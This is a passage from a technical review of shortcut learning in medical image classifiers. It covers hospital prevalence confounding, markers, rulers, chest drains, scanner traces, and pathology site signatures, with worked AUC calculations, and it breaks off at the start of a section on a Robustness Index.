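The pooled network was no better within either hospital than a network trained there alone. Nearly all of the large apparent improvement in its overall AUC, 0.931, came from comparisons between hospitals. In about 73% of the positive–negative pairs behind this AUC, the positive image came from Mount Sinai and the negative one from NIH. To reach 0.931, the network must have ranked at least 97% of those pairs correctly, compared with about 80% of the pairs within Mount Sinai.

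In Indiana, the AUC of the network trained on pooled data fell to 0.815 (95% confidence interval 0.745 to 0.885). That was still the highest of the three networks, so pooling the data did no visible harm there, but the internal test had greatly overestimated the network's performance. When the researchers set the threshold to catch at least 95% of pneumonia cases, specificity was 0.706 on the internal test and 0.230 in Indiana, where only 1.3% of the alarms were correct. Pneumonia was so rare among the Indiana patients that even with the internal specificity, only about 3% of the alarms would have been correct.

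The two networks trained at a single site also did worse at each other's hospital, but their lower scores in Indiana could have been due to chance. The Indiana test had only 39 positive images, which could have been too few to detect a real drop.

### Why the hospital alone scores 0.86

Zech and colleagues also tested a trivial model that ignored the images and scored each case by its hospital's pneumonia rate. It had an AUC of 0.861 on the combined NIH and Mount Sinai test set.

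Let *h* be the share of positive images that come from the high-prevalence hospital, and *k* the share of negative images that come from it. A random positive image outscores a random negative one if the positive comes from the high-prevalence hospital and the negative from the other, which has probability *h*(1 − *k*). The two images tie if they come from the same hospital, which has probability *hk* + (1 − *h*)(1 − *k*). Ties count as half, so

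AUC = *h*(1 − *k*) + ½[*hk* + (1 − *h*)(1 − *k*)] = (1 + *h* − *k*) / 2

In the full data, Mount Sinai supplied 14,515 of the 15,868 positive images, so *h* is 0.915. It supplied 27,881 of the 138,648 negative images, so *k* is 0.201.

AUC = (1 + 0.915 − 0.201) / 2 = 0.857

The small difference from 0.861 arises because pneumonia was slightly more common among the Mount Sinai test images (about 36%, judging by the accuracy figures) than in the full data.

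A network can use this information only if it can tell the hospitals apart. Zech and colleagues trained a network to identify the hospital, and it was right for 22,050 of 22,062 NIH images and 8,386 of 8,388 Mount Sinai images, more than 99.9% of each. The clues were spread across the image. When the researchers divided each of 100 NIH images into 49 regions, an average of 36 regions per image were each enough to identify NIH with at least 95% certainty. Cropping out a corner with a telltale marker would therefore not have hidden the hospital.

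### Changing only the prevalence

A network may recognise the hospital without using that information to predict pneumonia. Mount Sinai patients were older and sicker, and their pneumonia may have been more visible, which could also explain the pooled result. Even the network trained only at Mount Sinai, which could not have learned that NIH patients rarely have pneumonia, scored 0.862 on the combined test.

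To isolate the effect of prevalence, Zech and colleagues drew five cohorts with 10,000 patients from each hospital and an overall pneumonia prevalence of 5%. The cohorts differed only in how the pneumonia cases were split between the hospitals. The "hospital alone" column below shows the formula's result for each cohort.

| Prevalence at Mount Sinai | Prevalence at NIH | AUC of hospital alone | Network's internal AUC | Network's AUC in Indiana |
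|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.76 | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.71 | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.50 | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.71 | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.76 | 0.849 | 0.683 |

When pneumonia was equally prevalent at both hospitals, the network did about as well on the Indiana data as on the internal test. Any imbalance raised the internal AUC, and a larger imbalance raised it more. This happened even when the researchers made NIH the hospital with more pneumonia, so the effect cannot be due only to Mount Sinai patients looking sicker. The experiment is strong evidence that networks use differences in prevalence between hospitals.

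The study is weaker evidence that relying on hospital or department makes classifiers perform worse elsewhere. The AUC in Indiana fell from 0.732 (confidence interval 0.645 to 0.819) to 0.641 (0.552 to 0.730) in the most extreme cohort, but the intervals overlap considerably.

### COVID-19 images from separate sources

The imbalance is greatest when all the positive images come from one source and all the negative images from another. Then *h* is 1 and *k* is 0, and predicting from the source alone gives an AUC of 1. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2020) reports that many early COVID-19 classifiers used datasets of this kind.

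DeGrave and colleagues built their first dataset in the usual way, with 408 COVID-positive X-rays from an online collection that volunteers had assembled from journal figures and websites, and NIH's 112,120 X-rays as negatives. In their second dataset, the negatives came from a single hospital and the positives came from several hospitals at a later time. This dataset seemed safer because both halves came from the Valencia region of Spain and the same research team had published them.

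Networks trained on the first dataset did well on its held-out images but, according to the researchers, lost half their predictive performance on the Spanish images. Networks trained on the Spanish images also did well on images from their own dataset and poorly on the other, so drawing both halves from one region had not solved the problem.

The researchers tested other explanations for the gap. Simpler models did no better, so network size was not the cause. The gap might also have arisen because journals print unusually clear cases, while many of the Spanish patients had a positive laboratory test but normal-looking lungs. However, it remained when the researchers counted Spanish images as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19.

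To find out what the networks were using, DeGrave and colleagues made saliency maps, which estimate how much each pixel contributes to the output. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also highlighted the left/right markers, the image edges and the diaphragm. The researchers then trained another network to make negative images resemble positive ones and vice versa. This network changed the opacity of the lungs, which is a real sign of the disease, but it also changed the markers and the borders.

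They checked these findings by editing images. In one test, they swapped the markers on a COVID-positive and a COVID-negative X-ray. The predicted odds of COVID-19 rose about a million-fold for the negative image and fell about 280-fold for the positive one. At most four of 1,000 swaps of random patches of the same size had a larger effect. Moving a patient's shoulders to the top of the image, where they tended to appear in the positive source, raised the odds about 700-fold. These are single examples, but they are direct evidence that the classifier relied on the markers and shoulder position, because the lungs stayed the same.

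DeGrave and colleagues also warn that an external test can miss a shortcut. Patients' positions differed between positive and negative images in similar ways in both datasets, so a network that used position would keep some of its advantage on the other dataset. They conclude that only a minority of the networks' performance came from genuine signs of COVID-19. This is partly an inference, because they measured the half of the performance that was lost in external testing but not how much of the rest came from such shared cues.

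### A classifier for one hospital

A developer could object that a classifier used only on Mount Sinai patients does not need to work in Indiana or Spain. By this argument, its internal score at Mount Sinai is the relevant one, and differences between hospitals cannot cause it to make errors.

Zech and colleagues note that one hospital can contain several sources of images. At Mount Sinai, the inpatient wards used portable Konica Minolta scanners and the emergency department used Fujifilm scanners. The archive stored the Fujifilm images with black and white reversed. A network identified the correct department for all 6,254 test images. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1%) than in the emergency department (32.8%), so scanner type was correlated with the disease. The researchers learned about the different scanners only afterwards, when they looked through the images by hand.

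This shows that the risk exists, but in this case the department barely predicted disease. The wards supplied about 94% of the positive portable images and about 92% of the negative ones, so the formula gives the department an AUC of only 0.51. Departments within a hospital could differ more than this, and *RoentMod*, a recent paper on artificially modifying chest X-rays, mentions intensive care and outpatients as an example. If a dataset had equal numbers of images from an intensive care unit with 40% prevalence and a clinic with 5%, the department alone would have an AUC of 0.75.

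*Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables* (Badgeley, Zech and colleagues, 2019) provides stronger evidence. Its dataset contains 23,602 hip X-rays from the Mount Sinai health system, 3% of which show a fracture. It also includes five facts about each patient, such as age and whether the patient had recently fallen, and 14 about the care process, such as the scanner, the department and whether the doctor had marked the order as a priority.

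The image predicted all 19 variables to some extent, with an AUC of 1.00 for the scanner model, 0.98 for its manufacturer and 0.79 for whether the order was marked as priority. It predicted fracture with an AUC of 0.78. Care-process variables predicted fracture better without the image, with an AUC of 0.89, and adding the image did not improve the result.

The researchers then tested the same classifier on different test sets. Each set kept the 207 fracture images but took its comparison images from patients increasingly similar to those with fractures.

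| How the comparison images were matched to the fractures | AUC for fracture |
|---|---|
| Chosen at random | 0.77 |
| Same age and sex | 0.76 |
| All five patient facts | 0.67 |
| Patient facts and care process | 0.52 |

When patients with and without hip fractures had similar histories and had passed through the hospital in a similar way, the classifier's AUC was 0.52, which is indistinguishable from chance. Neither an internal test from the same health system nor matching by age and sex had revealed this problem, though a careful developer might consider such matching sufficient.

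The design of this classifier made such a failure likely. Badgeley and colleagues shrank each X-ray to 299 × 299 pixels, in which a fine crack may be invisible, and passed it through a network pretrained on everyday photographs. They kept only the ten numbers that captured the most variation between images. The scanner model was the best predictor of eight of these, so the classifier received a lot of information about the scanner and perhaps very little about the bone.

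A different hip-fracture classifier, built in Australia by Gale and colleagues, kept an AUC of 0.99 after the same kind of matching, although fewer variables were available to match on. They had trained it on about twice as many images, in which fractures were four times as common, and had first cropped each image to the hip joint at much higher resolution. A classifier can therefore avoid relying on the care process, at least when the disease is clearly visible and the input image shows it in detail.

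The one-hospital objection also depends on a stable shortcut being harmless. Zech and colleagues point out that pneumonia may be more common on portable X-rays at nearly every hospital, so a classifier that gives those X-rays higher scores could pass every external test. But the higher scores would add little for the doctor who ordered the portable X-ray, who already knows that the patient is very ill.

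The doctor may also count that fact twice, once from the patient's record and again through the classifier's score. Badgeley and colleagues simulated this by combining the score with the patient facts as if the two were independent. The AUC was 0.84, compared with 0.86 for a model that received the image and the facts together and could allow for the overlap. The loss is small, but it occurs within the original hospital, where the objection implies there should be none.

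### Knees, beer and refried beans

Pneumonia and fractures do appear on X-rays, so it is difficult to tell how much of a classifier's success comes from detecting them. In 2024, Hill, Koback and Schilling of Dartmouth Health got around this difficulty by training networks to predict traits that should not be visible on a knee X-ray, namely whether people avoided beer or refried beans. They used more than 25,000 images from a national study of osteoarthritis, according to Medical Economics (2024). The AUC was 0.73 for beer and 0.63 for beans, as Health Imaging's *How AI 'cheating' could impact algorithm reliability* reports.

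The researchers attribute these results to confounders such as the clinical site and the X-ray equipment. People at different sites may eat differently, and the sites leave traces in the images. But removing the differences between sites and manufacturers had only a limited effect, because the networks found other patterns. In Dartmouth Health's *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer*, Hill says that when you stop a network from learning one of these cues, "it will instead learn another it previously ignored." The networks could also predict the year an X-ray was taken.

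Some of the remaining signal may come from the patients themselves, because X-rays contain information about sex, age and body size, all of which could be related to drinking beer. The AUC of 0.73 therefore can't be attributed to the hospital alone. Still, the experiment shows that an AUC well above 0.5 is poor evidence that an X-ray displays what a network predicts. This matters most when researchers claim that a network has found a sign of disease that no radiologist can see. The researchers add that a network's ability to learn the site or the year does not prove that it uses them in other tasks.

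### Multi-site tests in 2025 and 2026

Newer networks still lose accuracy at new hospitals in some tests, but the size of the loss varies widely. Rafferty and Rajan (2025), in *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, trained seven types of network on each of four public datasets and tested them on all four. The datasets were CheXpert from Stanford, MIMIC-CXR from Boston, ChestX-ray14 from NIH and PadChest from Spain. To remove one obvious difference between the datasets, they used only images taken with the beam passing from the patient's back to the front. The table shows the average AUC over six labels for DenseNet161, which had the highest internal AUC on three of the four datasets.

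| Trained on | Tested on CheXpert | Tested on MIMIC-CXR | Tested on ChestX-ray14 | Tested on PadChest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CheXpert | 0.848 | 0.561 | 0.550 | 0.766 |
| MIMIC-CXR | 0.501 | 0.879 | 0.478 | 0.490 |
| ChestX-ray14 | 0.516 | 0.652 | 0.921 | 0.723 |
| PadChest | 0.646 | 0.578 | 0.814 | 0.944 |

The internal results average 0.90 and the external ones 0.61. Rafferty and Rajan also trained a network to identify the dataset an image came from, and it did so with nearly perfect accuracy, so networks can still exploit the traces that Zech and colleagues found seven years earlier.

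Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, got a very different result. They trained a closely related network, DenseNet-121, on the same NIH collection and tested it on images from Stanford and from two hospitals in Hanoi. On the findings the datasets shared, the AUC fell only from 0.857 to 0.824 at Stanford and rose from 0.829 to 0.893 in Hanoi. A vision transformer, a newer type of network that processes an image as a sequence of patches, showed the same pattern.

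The two studies report 0.516 and 0.824 for much the same transfer, from NIH to Stanford. Several differences between them could have contributed to this gap. Chapagai and colleagues used Stanford images labelled by panels of radiologists, while Rafferty and Rajan used labels that software had extracted from reports, and the two teams tested different sets of findings. Chapagai and colleagues also randomly varied the brightness, contrast and position of their training images, which may have made the networks rely less on each hospital's style.

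Another reason for caution about the larger losses is that they depended heavily on the type of network. Among networks that Rafferty and Rajan trained on MIMIC-CXR, the AUC on PadChest ranged from 0.485 to 0.860. They trained each network with a single random seed, so some of this spread could be due to chance. The loss clearly depends on more than which two hospitals are involved, and 0.61 is not a good general estimate of how well a chest X-ray classifier will do elsewhere.

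The networks may have scored better in Hanoi because the labels there were more accurate, so the improvement does not show that they were free of shortcuts. Five radiologists had agreed on each Hanoi label, whereas software had extracted the NIH labels from reports. Zech and colleagues had predicted in 2018 that cleaner external labels could have this effect. The selection of cases also affects scores. *CXR-LT 2026 Challenge* (2026), which compared classifiers on a Spanish internal test set and an NIH external one, warns against attributing the difference in performance to the hospital alone. Its external set contained only 79 images, which the organisers had chosen by searching reports for particular conditions.

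A classifier that still ranks patients well at a new hospital may need a different threshold. At Stanford, the DenseNet-121 of Chapagai and colleagues ranked patients reasonably well for edema (fluid in the lungs), with an AUC of 0.83. But with the threshold that had suited NIH, its sensitivity fell from 0.424 to 0.008, so it missed more than 99% of the cases. This can happen when the scores of healthy and sick patients all shift downwards, so that their order stays the same but nearly everyone falls below the threshold.

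The direction of the shift is hard to predict. In the same study, the vision transformer's sensitivity to atelectasis (collapsed lung tissue) rose from 0.495 to 0.700 at Stanford. Most of the networks that Rafferty and Rajan moved between hospitals had very high sensitivity and very low specificity, the opposite problem to the missed edema. Chapagai and colleagues recommend choosing new thresholds on a sample of local patients before using a classifier. That would correct a uniform shift in the scores but would not change how the classifier ranks patients, so any shortcut that affects the ranking would remain.

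## Rulers, tubes, text marks and device traces in medical images

A classifier that identifies which hospital an image came from must use traces in the image, such as a metal letter, a tube or the grain typical of one machine. Clinicians add some traces when they take the picture, including rulers, surgical ink and the left/right markers on X-rays. Tubes and implants come from the patient's treatment. Other traces come from the machine and its software, and people often can't see them. The origin of a trace affects which patients the classifier misclassifies and how easily a developer can remove the trace.

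### Ink and rulers on the skin

Surgeons often mark a suspicious mole with violet ink before cutting it out, so melanoma can be more common among inked moles. The ink is a mild form of label leakage because it reflects a doctor's suspicion, though not the final diagnosis. *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (Winkler, Fink et al., 2019) tested how ink affects a classifier approved for the European market, using images of 23 melanomas and 107 harmless moles with ink, without ink, and cropped to remove the ink.

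Clinicians put rulers in photographs to record a mole's size. For *Association between different scale bars in dermoscopic images and diagnostic performance* (2021), Winkler, Sies and colleagues digitally added different manufacturers' scale bars to images of 130 lesions, again 23 melanomas and 107 harmless moles. They gave a commercial classifier six sets of images with scale bars and one set without. The counts below are calculated from the percentages in the two papers.

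| Test images | Melanomas flagged (of 23) | Harmless moles flagged (of 107) |
|---|---|---|
| 2019, no ink | 22 | 17 |
| 2019, with ink | 23 | 58 |
| 2019, cropped to exclude the ink | 23 | 3 |
| 2021, no scale bar | 20 | 13 |
| 2021, the four most harmful scale bars | 20–22 | 60–107 |

Ink more than tripled the false alarms. Four of the six scale bars had an even larger effect, and with at least one of them the classifier flagged every harmless mole. Since only the bar changed, this is direct evidence that the classifier relied on it.

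Two of the four harmful bars significantly lowered the AUC, one to 0.848 and the other to 0.520, which is barely better than chance. The other two caused many false alarms without significantly changing the AUC, which suggests that they raised the scores of melanomas and benign moles alike. A higher threshold might correct that, but only in a clinic that uses the same bar in every photograph.

The classifier did reasonably well without a bar, unlike the invented rule that misses every cancer without a ruler. It may still miss a few melanomas because no bar is present. It flagged 20 of the 23 melanomas without a bar and as many as 22 with one, but the sample is too small to show whether that increase was real. The experiment also does not show why the classifier responds to bars. Bars may have appeared more often beside melanomas in its training images, or it may respond to the dark lines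 as if they were a feature of the skin.

### Chest drains and hidden stratification

After doctors insert a chest drain to treat a pneumothorax, they X-ray the patient again to check progress. These later images show both the disease and the tube, so a classifier can learn to find the tube, which undiagnosed patients don't have.

*Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) reports that a network trained on the NIH collection of chest X-rays detected pneumothorax better in patients with a chest drain. A radiologist reviewing the network's errors noticed that many of the missed pneumothoraces were in patients without a drain. The radiologist then recorded whether each test image showed a drain, and 80% of the pneumothorax images did. The network's AUC was 0.94 for pneumothorax with a drain,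 0.77 without, and 0.87 overall. When it flagged an image as pneumothorax, it was right 90% of the time if there was a drain and 60% if there wasn't.

This is a case of *hidden stratification*, in which a dataset contains an unlabelled subgroup whose failure the average conceals. If all the positive images are compared with the same negative ones, the overall AUC is the average of the subgroups' AUCs, weighted by their size. Suppose that a classifier has an AUC of 0.94 for the 80% of cases with a drain and ranks the other 20% at random:

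overall AUC = 0.8 × 0.94 + 0.2 × 0.50 = 0.85

That figure looks respectable even though the classifier is useless for untreated patients. By the same rule, the reported subgroup figures would average 0.91 instead of 0.87. The comparison images therefore probably differed between the calculations, so the exact size of the gap is uncertain.

Hidden stratification doesn't always involve a spurious cue. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues also re-examined the Australian hip-fracture classifier that had kept its AUC after matching. The classifier detected 98.1% of 643 fractures but only 90% of the 38 subtle ones, which are harder to see. The researchers name rarity and inaccurate labels as other causes of hidden stratification.

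A larger study from Munich gives better evidence about drains. Rueckel, Huemmer and colleagues (2021), in *Pneumothorax detection in chest radiographs*, tested several classifiers on 3,062 X-rays of patients lying on their backs. Tubes appeared in 507 of the 677 images with a pneumothorax on one side (74.9%) and in 293 of the 2,302 images without a pneumothorax (12.7%). The formula for the AUC of the hospital alone also works for tubes:

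AUC of the tube alone = (1 + 0.749 − 0.127) / 2 = 0.81

The established classifiers, trained on public data, reached at most 0.778. A program that could only detect tubes would have beaten them.

In the Munich data, 41% of the pneumothoraces without a chest tube were under 1 cm wide, as were 40% of those with one. The tendency of doctors to leave small pneumothoraces untreated therefore doesn't explain why cases without a tube were harder to detect. An intermediate version of the researchers' own classifier had an AUC of 0.601 for cases without a tube and 0.767 for cases with one. It could not discriminate at all when the pneumothorax images had no tubes and the comparison images did.

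Rueckel and colleagues had people outline the pneumothorax in the training images to direct the network to the disease itself. Their final version trained on outlines for all 3,993 positive images. Its AUC was 0.831 without a tube and 0.892 with one, a gap of 0.06, down from 0.17. The outlines may not explain all of the improvement, because this version also trained on images from many more clinics. The intermediate version had outlines for 47% of its positive images, and its overall AUC was only 0.726.

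*Threshold optimization in AI chest radiography analysis* describes a newer system from other developers. Its training included annotated X-rays of patients lying down, which helped stop it from mistaking drains for pneumothorax.

### Contrast and sharpness in COVID-19 X-rays

Zhang, Griner and colleagues (2023), in *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*, call contrast and sharpness "intrinsic" shortcuts. Few people would notice that one group of X-rays is slightly sharper than another, whereas a radiologist can see a drain. Both properties depend on the equipment, its settings and the manufacturer's software, so they can correlate with the label whenever positive and negative images come from different places. They are hard to remove because signs of disease also consist of differences in contrast and detail.

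The researchers built networks called shortcut detectives to find these differences before anyone trains a classifier on the data. They randomly divided 46,894 normal chest X-rays from a Boston hospital in half, altered the sharpness of one half, and trained a network to tell the halves apart. None of the images showed disease, so the network could learn only about sharpness. They trained another network on contrast in the same way.

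Each detective had to pass two tests on COVID-19 images from Henry Ford Health, an American hospital group. In the first, a detective should not be able to separate the positive and negative images, because both came from the same hospitals and the same months. The AUCs were between 0.47 and 0.56, close to chance. In the second, the researchers altered the sharpness or contrast of one class, and the detectives separated the classes perfectly.

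Zhang and colleagues then applied the detectives to other COVID-19 datasets. They also trained one COVID-19 classifier on COVIDx, a public collection, and another on the Henry Ford images.

| Dataset | AUC of sharpness detective | AUC of contrast detective | AUC of classifier trained on COVIDx | AUC of classifier trained on Henry Ford |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVIDx | 0.84 | 0.81 | 1.00 (internal) | – |
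| Wisconsin | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.60 | 0.77 |
| Valencia | 0.47 | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.79 |
| American multi-centre collection | 0.45 | 0.53 | 0.57 | 0.75 |

A network trained without any COVID-19 cases could separate positive from negative images in COVIDx quite well. The classifier trained on COVIDx had a perfect internal score but did little better than chance on external data. The Henry Ford classifier scored only 0.78 internally but performed nearly as well on external data.

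This shows that COVIDx contains the differences, but not how much the classifier relied on them. The detectives reached 0.84 at most, so contrast or sharpness alone is unlikely to explain a score of 1.00. Other differences between the sources, such as markers, may also have contributed.

The contrast detective also separated real X-rays from synthetic ones made by a generative model, with an AUC of 0.95 once the labels are reversed. Developers who add synthetic images to only one class could therefore introduce a new shortcut.

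### Magnetic field strength in breast MRI

In the COVID-19 collections, images from different sources differed in many ways at once. *SpurBreast* (Won, De Neve and colleagues, 2025) used images from a single hospital to study one cue at a time. The researchers started with MRI scans of more than 900 patients with breast cancer and trained networks to tell slices with a tumour from slices without one. Some patients were scanned at a magnetic field strength of 1.5 tesla and others at 3 tesla. Stronger fields give a cleaner signal, but the researchers report that people cannot tell the two kinds of image apart by eye.

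For each cue, they chose training and validation images in which the cue matched the label perfectly. For example, every tumour slice came from a 1.5-tesla scanner and every tumour-free slice from a 3-tesla one. They selected the 150 test patients at random. The table gives the accuracy of a convolutional network, ResNet-50, and a vision transformer, ViT-B.

| Cue that matched the label | Training images | Validation accuracy (ResNet-50 / ViT-B) | Test accuracy (ResNet-50 / ViT-B) |
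|---|---|---|---|
| None, small random sample | 6,490 | 71% / 75% | 77% / 79% |
| Field strength | 9,562 | 99% / 99% | 52% / 55% |
| Image flipped vertically | 24,138 | 100% / 100% | 52% / 52% |
| Ethnicity | 4,974 | 85% / 81% | 72% / 71% |
| Menopause | 10,488 | 85% / 71% | 71% / 69% |
| Type of surgery | 7,860 | 70% / 75% | 74% / 77% |

When the MRI scanner's field strength matched the label perfectly, networks learned almost nothing about tumours. Ten repetitions with different patients gave the same result. Ethnicity did far less harm when it matched the label perfectly, probably because it is much harder to recognise from a breast MRI slice. A perfectly correlated cue is therefore a strong shortcut only if the network can also detect it easily.

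In the published peer reviews of the paper by Won and colleagues, one reviewer objected that the experiments used different numbers of images, which makes them hard to compare, and tested each cue in only one direction. These are fair criticisms of the smaller effects, but they don't undermine the main result, because the field-strength networks had more training images than the small random sample and still scored over 20 percentage points lower. A more important limitation is that few real datasets have a perfect correlation, in which no training image contradicts the cue.

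### Two machines of the same model

Photoacoustic imaging is a newer technique that heats tissue slightly with laser pulses and turns the ultrasound the tissue gives off into a picture of where light was absorbed. Bender, Knopp and colleagues (2026) used it in *Photoacoustic device fingerprints induce bias in deep learning models* to study what happens when the correlation is only partial. Their data came from 295 people in Erlangen, about half of whom had peripheral artery disease, a narrowing of the arteries, usually in the legs. Each person had a calf scan on one of two machines of the same model.

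The machines left different traces. One had several broken sensors, which produced streaks, and electrical interference, which produced faint rings. In the other, every eighth sensor responded slightly too early. The researchers wrote a five-step correction that realigned the early signals, reduced the interference, averaged repeated measurements, filled in for the broken sensors and moved the skin to the same depth in every image. After correction, a statistical measure of how strongly the images depended on the machine fell from 0.44 to 0.19, where 0 means no dependence.

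After all these corrections, a network could still identify the machine with an AUC of 1.00 on 64 test subjects. Even with only a 3 mm wide square of tissue, about 1% of the image, it had an AUC of 0.98 using all the laser wavelengths and 0.74 using one.

To find out whether a disease classifier would use this information, the researchers trained networks on selected groups of 96 people. Half were ill, and half had been scanned on each machine. With these equal numbers, the correlation between machine and disease is

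φ = share of machine 1's subjects who are ill − share of machine 2's subjects who are ill

When the correlation between machine and illness was φ = −0.5, 25% of the people scanned on machine 1 were ill, compared with 75% on machine 2. A classifier trained on these scans did well on test data with the same or a stronger correlation, but got steadily worse as the correlation weakened and then reversed. Its specificity differed by 50 percentage points between the machines, and its sensitivity by 31. For a classifier trained with φ = 0, the differences were 7 and 13 points, which could be due to chance.

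The bias was already visible at a correlation of 0.25, when 62.5% of one machine's subjects and 37.5% of the other's were ill. Two clinics could easily differ by that much. The correlation in the full Erlangen data was only about 0.05, so the experiment shows a risk rather than a failure that had already happened there.

The disease was also hard to recognise, with an AUC of about 0.77, while the machine was easy to identify. Bender and colleagues expect weaker effects where the disease is more obvious or the machines are more alike. Their two machines were different versions of the same model, which may have made them unusually easy to tell apart.

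### Is it enough to remove the mark?

Cropping out surgical ink, which lies beside the mole, reduced false alarms from 58 to 3. Uncropped images without ink produced 17, so removing other surroundings or enlarging the mole may also have helped. A ruler at the edge of a photograph should be just as easy to crop out.

Drains are harder to remove from an image because they often cross the lung. Cropping them out would remove tissue that the classifier needs, and painting over them would leave a drain-shaped patch that a network could learn to recognise. Developers can exclude the whole image instead. *Deep Learning-based Diagnosis and Localization of Pneumothorax on Portable Supine Chest X-ray* reports AUCs above 0.94 after excluding images with drains and marking the disease's location in the training images. However, that classifier was trained without images of drains, so a hospital would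 need to check how it performs on them.

Traces of the machine are usually spread through the whole image, so cropping and masking are largely ineffective. The 3 mm squares are an example from photoacoustic imaging, and most regions of an NIH X-ray were each enough to identify the hospital. Zhang and colleagues describe an earlier COVID-19 dataset whose developers had removed everything except the lungs. This removed the markers but left shortcuts in the lung tissue, and a nearly perfect classifier failed on real clinical data.

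Correcting the images can also give false reassurance. When Bender and colleagues plotted their images along the two main directions of variation, images from the two machines formed separate clusters before correction and overlapped substantially afterwards. A developer who checked only this plot might have concluded that the problem was nearly solved.

The most effective step in the photoacoustic study was balancing the data so that each machine's images came from the same share of ill people. The machine was still easy to identify, but knowing it no longer helped to predict the disease, and the classifier treated images from both machines about equally. Collecting the Henry Ford dataset's positive and negative images from the same hospitals over the same period had a similar effect. Balancing a dataset afterwards usually means discarding images, which is a serious drawback when there are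 only a few hundred patients.

Balancing also requires a record of which images contain the cue. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues needed a radiologist to label the drains by hand, and *Beyond Metadata* (2026) cautions that the information developers have about their images often doesn't match the subgroups in which classifiers fail. Noise and sharpness are harder to balance because, as *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) points out, clinical records don't include such signal properties.

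Using a single machine doesn't remove the problem either. Bender and colleagues note that sensors wear out and manufacturers update software, so a machine's traces change over time. If a study scans its patients in spring and its healthy volunteers in autumn, the state of the machine will be correlated with the disease.

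## Laboratory signatures in pathology slides and foundation models

A pathology slide goes through more processing than an X-ray, and each step can leave a trace of the laboratory. *The impact of site-specific digital histology signatures on deep learning model accuracy* (Howard, Dolezal and colleagues, 2021) calls the combined result a site-specific signature. Technicians either freeze the tissue or fix it in formalin and embed it in paraffin, and each method produces its own artefacts. Thicker slices take up more dye. The usual dyes are haematoxylin, which turns cell nuclei blue-purple, and eosin, which turns most of the rest pink. Their balance depends on the recipe and on how long the tissue sits in each. Finally, the scanner's calibration, magnification and file compression affect the digital image.

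Some differences between hospitals are biological, because hospitals treat different patients. A classifier cannot easily separate these from the technical ones.

The tint is the easiest part of the signature to see and correct. *Stain normalisation* adjusts a slide's colours to match a reference. When Howard and colleagues applied it to breast cancer slides, it reduced some colour differences between sites but barely changed those in fine texture.

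### Site signatures in The Cancer Genome Atlas

The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA) is a public collection of more than 20,000 digital slides from 24 types of tumour, with clinical and genetic data on the patients. Researchers have used it to train networks that predict gene mutations and survival from the slide alone. More than 140 institutions contributed slides, according to *Biased data, biased AI*.

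For six cancers, Howard and colleagues trained a network to identify the institution that had submitted each slide. The average AUC ranged from 0.964 for one type of lung cancer to 0.998 for one type of kidney cancer. A network given only the patients' clinical characteristics averaged 0.623, so differences between patients explain little of the slide network's performance. After stain normalisation, the AUC stayed above 0.85 for every cancer and every normalisation method.

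The researchers also built an artificial signature using slides from a single hospital, where real differences in staining should be small. A network had to pick out 23 target slides from 69 patients. When all the targets had an artificial staining flaw, the network's AUC was 1.00, and no normalisation method brought it below 0.934. Normalisation can therefore leave a stain difference detectable even when only the stain was changed.

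The sites in TCGA also differ in the traits that researchers train networks to predict. Among the breast cancer slides, the shares of tumours with oestrogen receptors and with mutations in the gene TP53 varied significantly by site, as did the patients' ancestry.

To measure the effect, Howard and colleagues compared two forms of cross-validation. In cross-validation, researchers divide the data into folds, train on all but one, test on the remaining one, and repeat until each fold has served as the test set. The standard method spreads each site's slides across the folds, so the network trains on slides from every site it is tested on. *Preserved-site* cross-validation keeps all of a site's slides in one fold. An optimisation program groups the sites so that each fold has a similar share of positive cases.

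Keeping each site in one fold lowered the AUC by an average of 0.069 across 58 features. Of the 56 features that networks could predict under the standard method, 20 could no longer be predicted. The table lists some of the features with larger losses and one that remained predictable.

| What the network predicted | AUC, sites spread across folds | AUC, each site in one fold |
|---|---|---|
| Genetic ancestry, breast cancer | 0.798 | 0.507 |
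| RHOA mutation, head and neck cancer | 0.733 | 0.470 |
| RNF43 mutation, colorectal cancer | 0.688 | 0.494 |
| ALK gene fusion, squamous lung cancer | 0.678 | 0.404 |
| Mucinous type, colorectal cancer | 0.788 | 0.712 |

Most features that pathologists can see under a microscope, such as tumour grade, remained predictable, as did some mutations, including BRAF in colorectal cancer. Some of the alterations that failed the test are rare, and chance may explain part of their decline. The test can also be too strict, because it penalises a true biological link that exists at only one site.

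Stain normalisation helped somewhat, reducing the share of predictable features that became undetectable in the stricter test from 35.7% to between 17.5% and 26.8%, depending on the method. Howard and colleagues therefore recommend normalising slides, but also ensuring that no site's slides appear in both training and testing.

### Does broad pretraining remove the signature?

These networks learned from labelled slides in one collection. Pathology foundation models learn from up to several million slides, mostly without diagnoses. One could argue that this removes the problem, because pretraining without labels cannot link a stain to a disease, and a model that has seen many stains should learn to disregard them.

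Pretraining uses no labels, so it cannot link staining to a diagnosis, but the small labelled dataset used later can. It is also doubtful that pretraining on many slides teaches a network to ignore staining. Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens (2026) explain in *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models* that pretraining rewards a network for capturing whatever recurs in the images, including staining. A network that fills in hidden patches, for instance, must reproduce their colour. Stains may also vary less than the number of slides suggests, because most leading models use slides from one institution or a few health systems, according to *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026).

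*Do Histopathological Foundation Models Eliminate Batch Effects?* (2024) found that they do not. The similarity between image patches' features depended most on the site the patches came from, and stain normalisation reduced this effect only slightly. However, the datasets were small, and the researchers chose them knowing they had strong batch effects.

### The Robustness Index

The Robustness Index measures whether a model's features group images by biology or by medical centre. The calculation has three steps:

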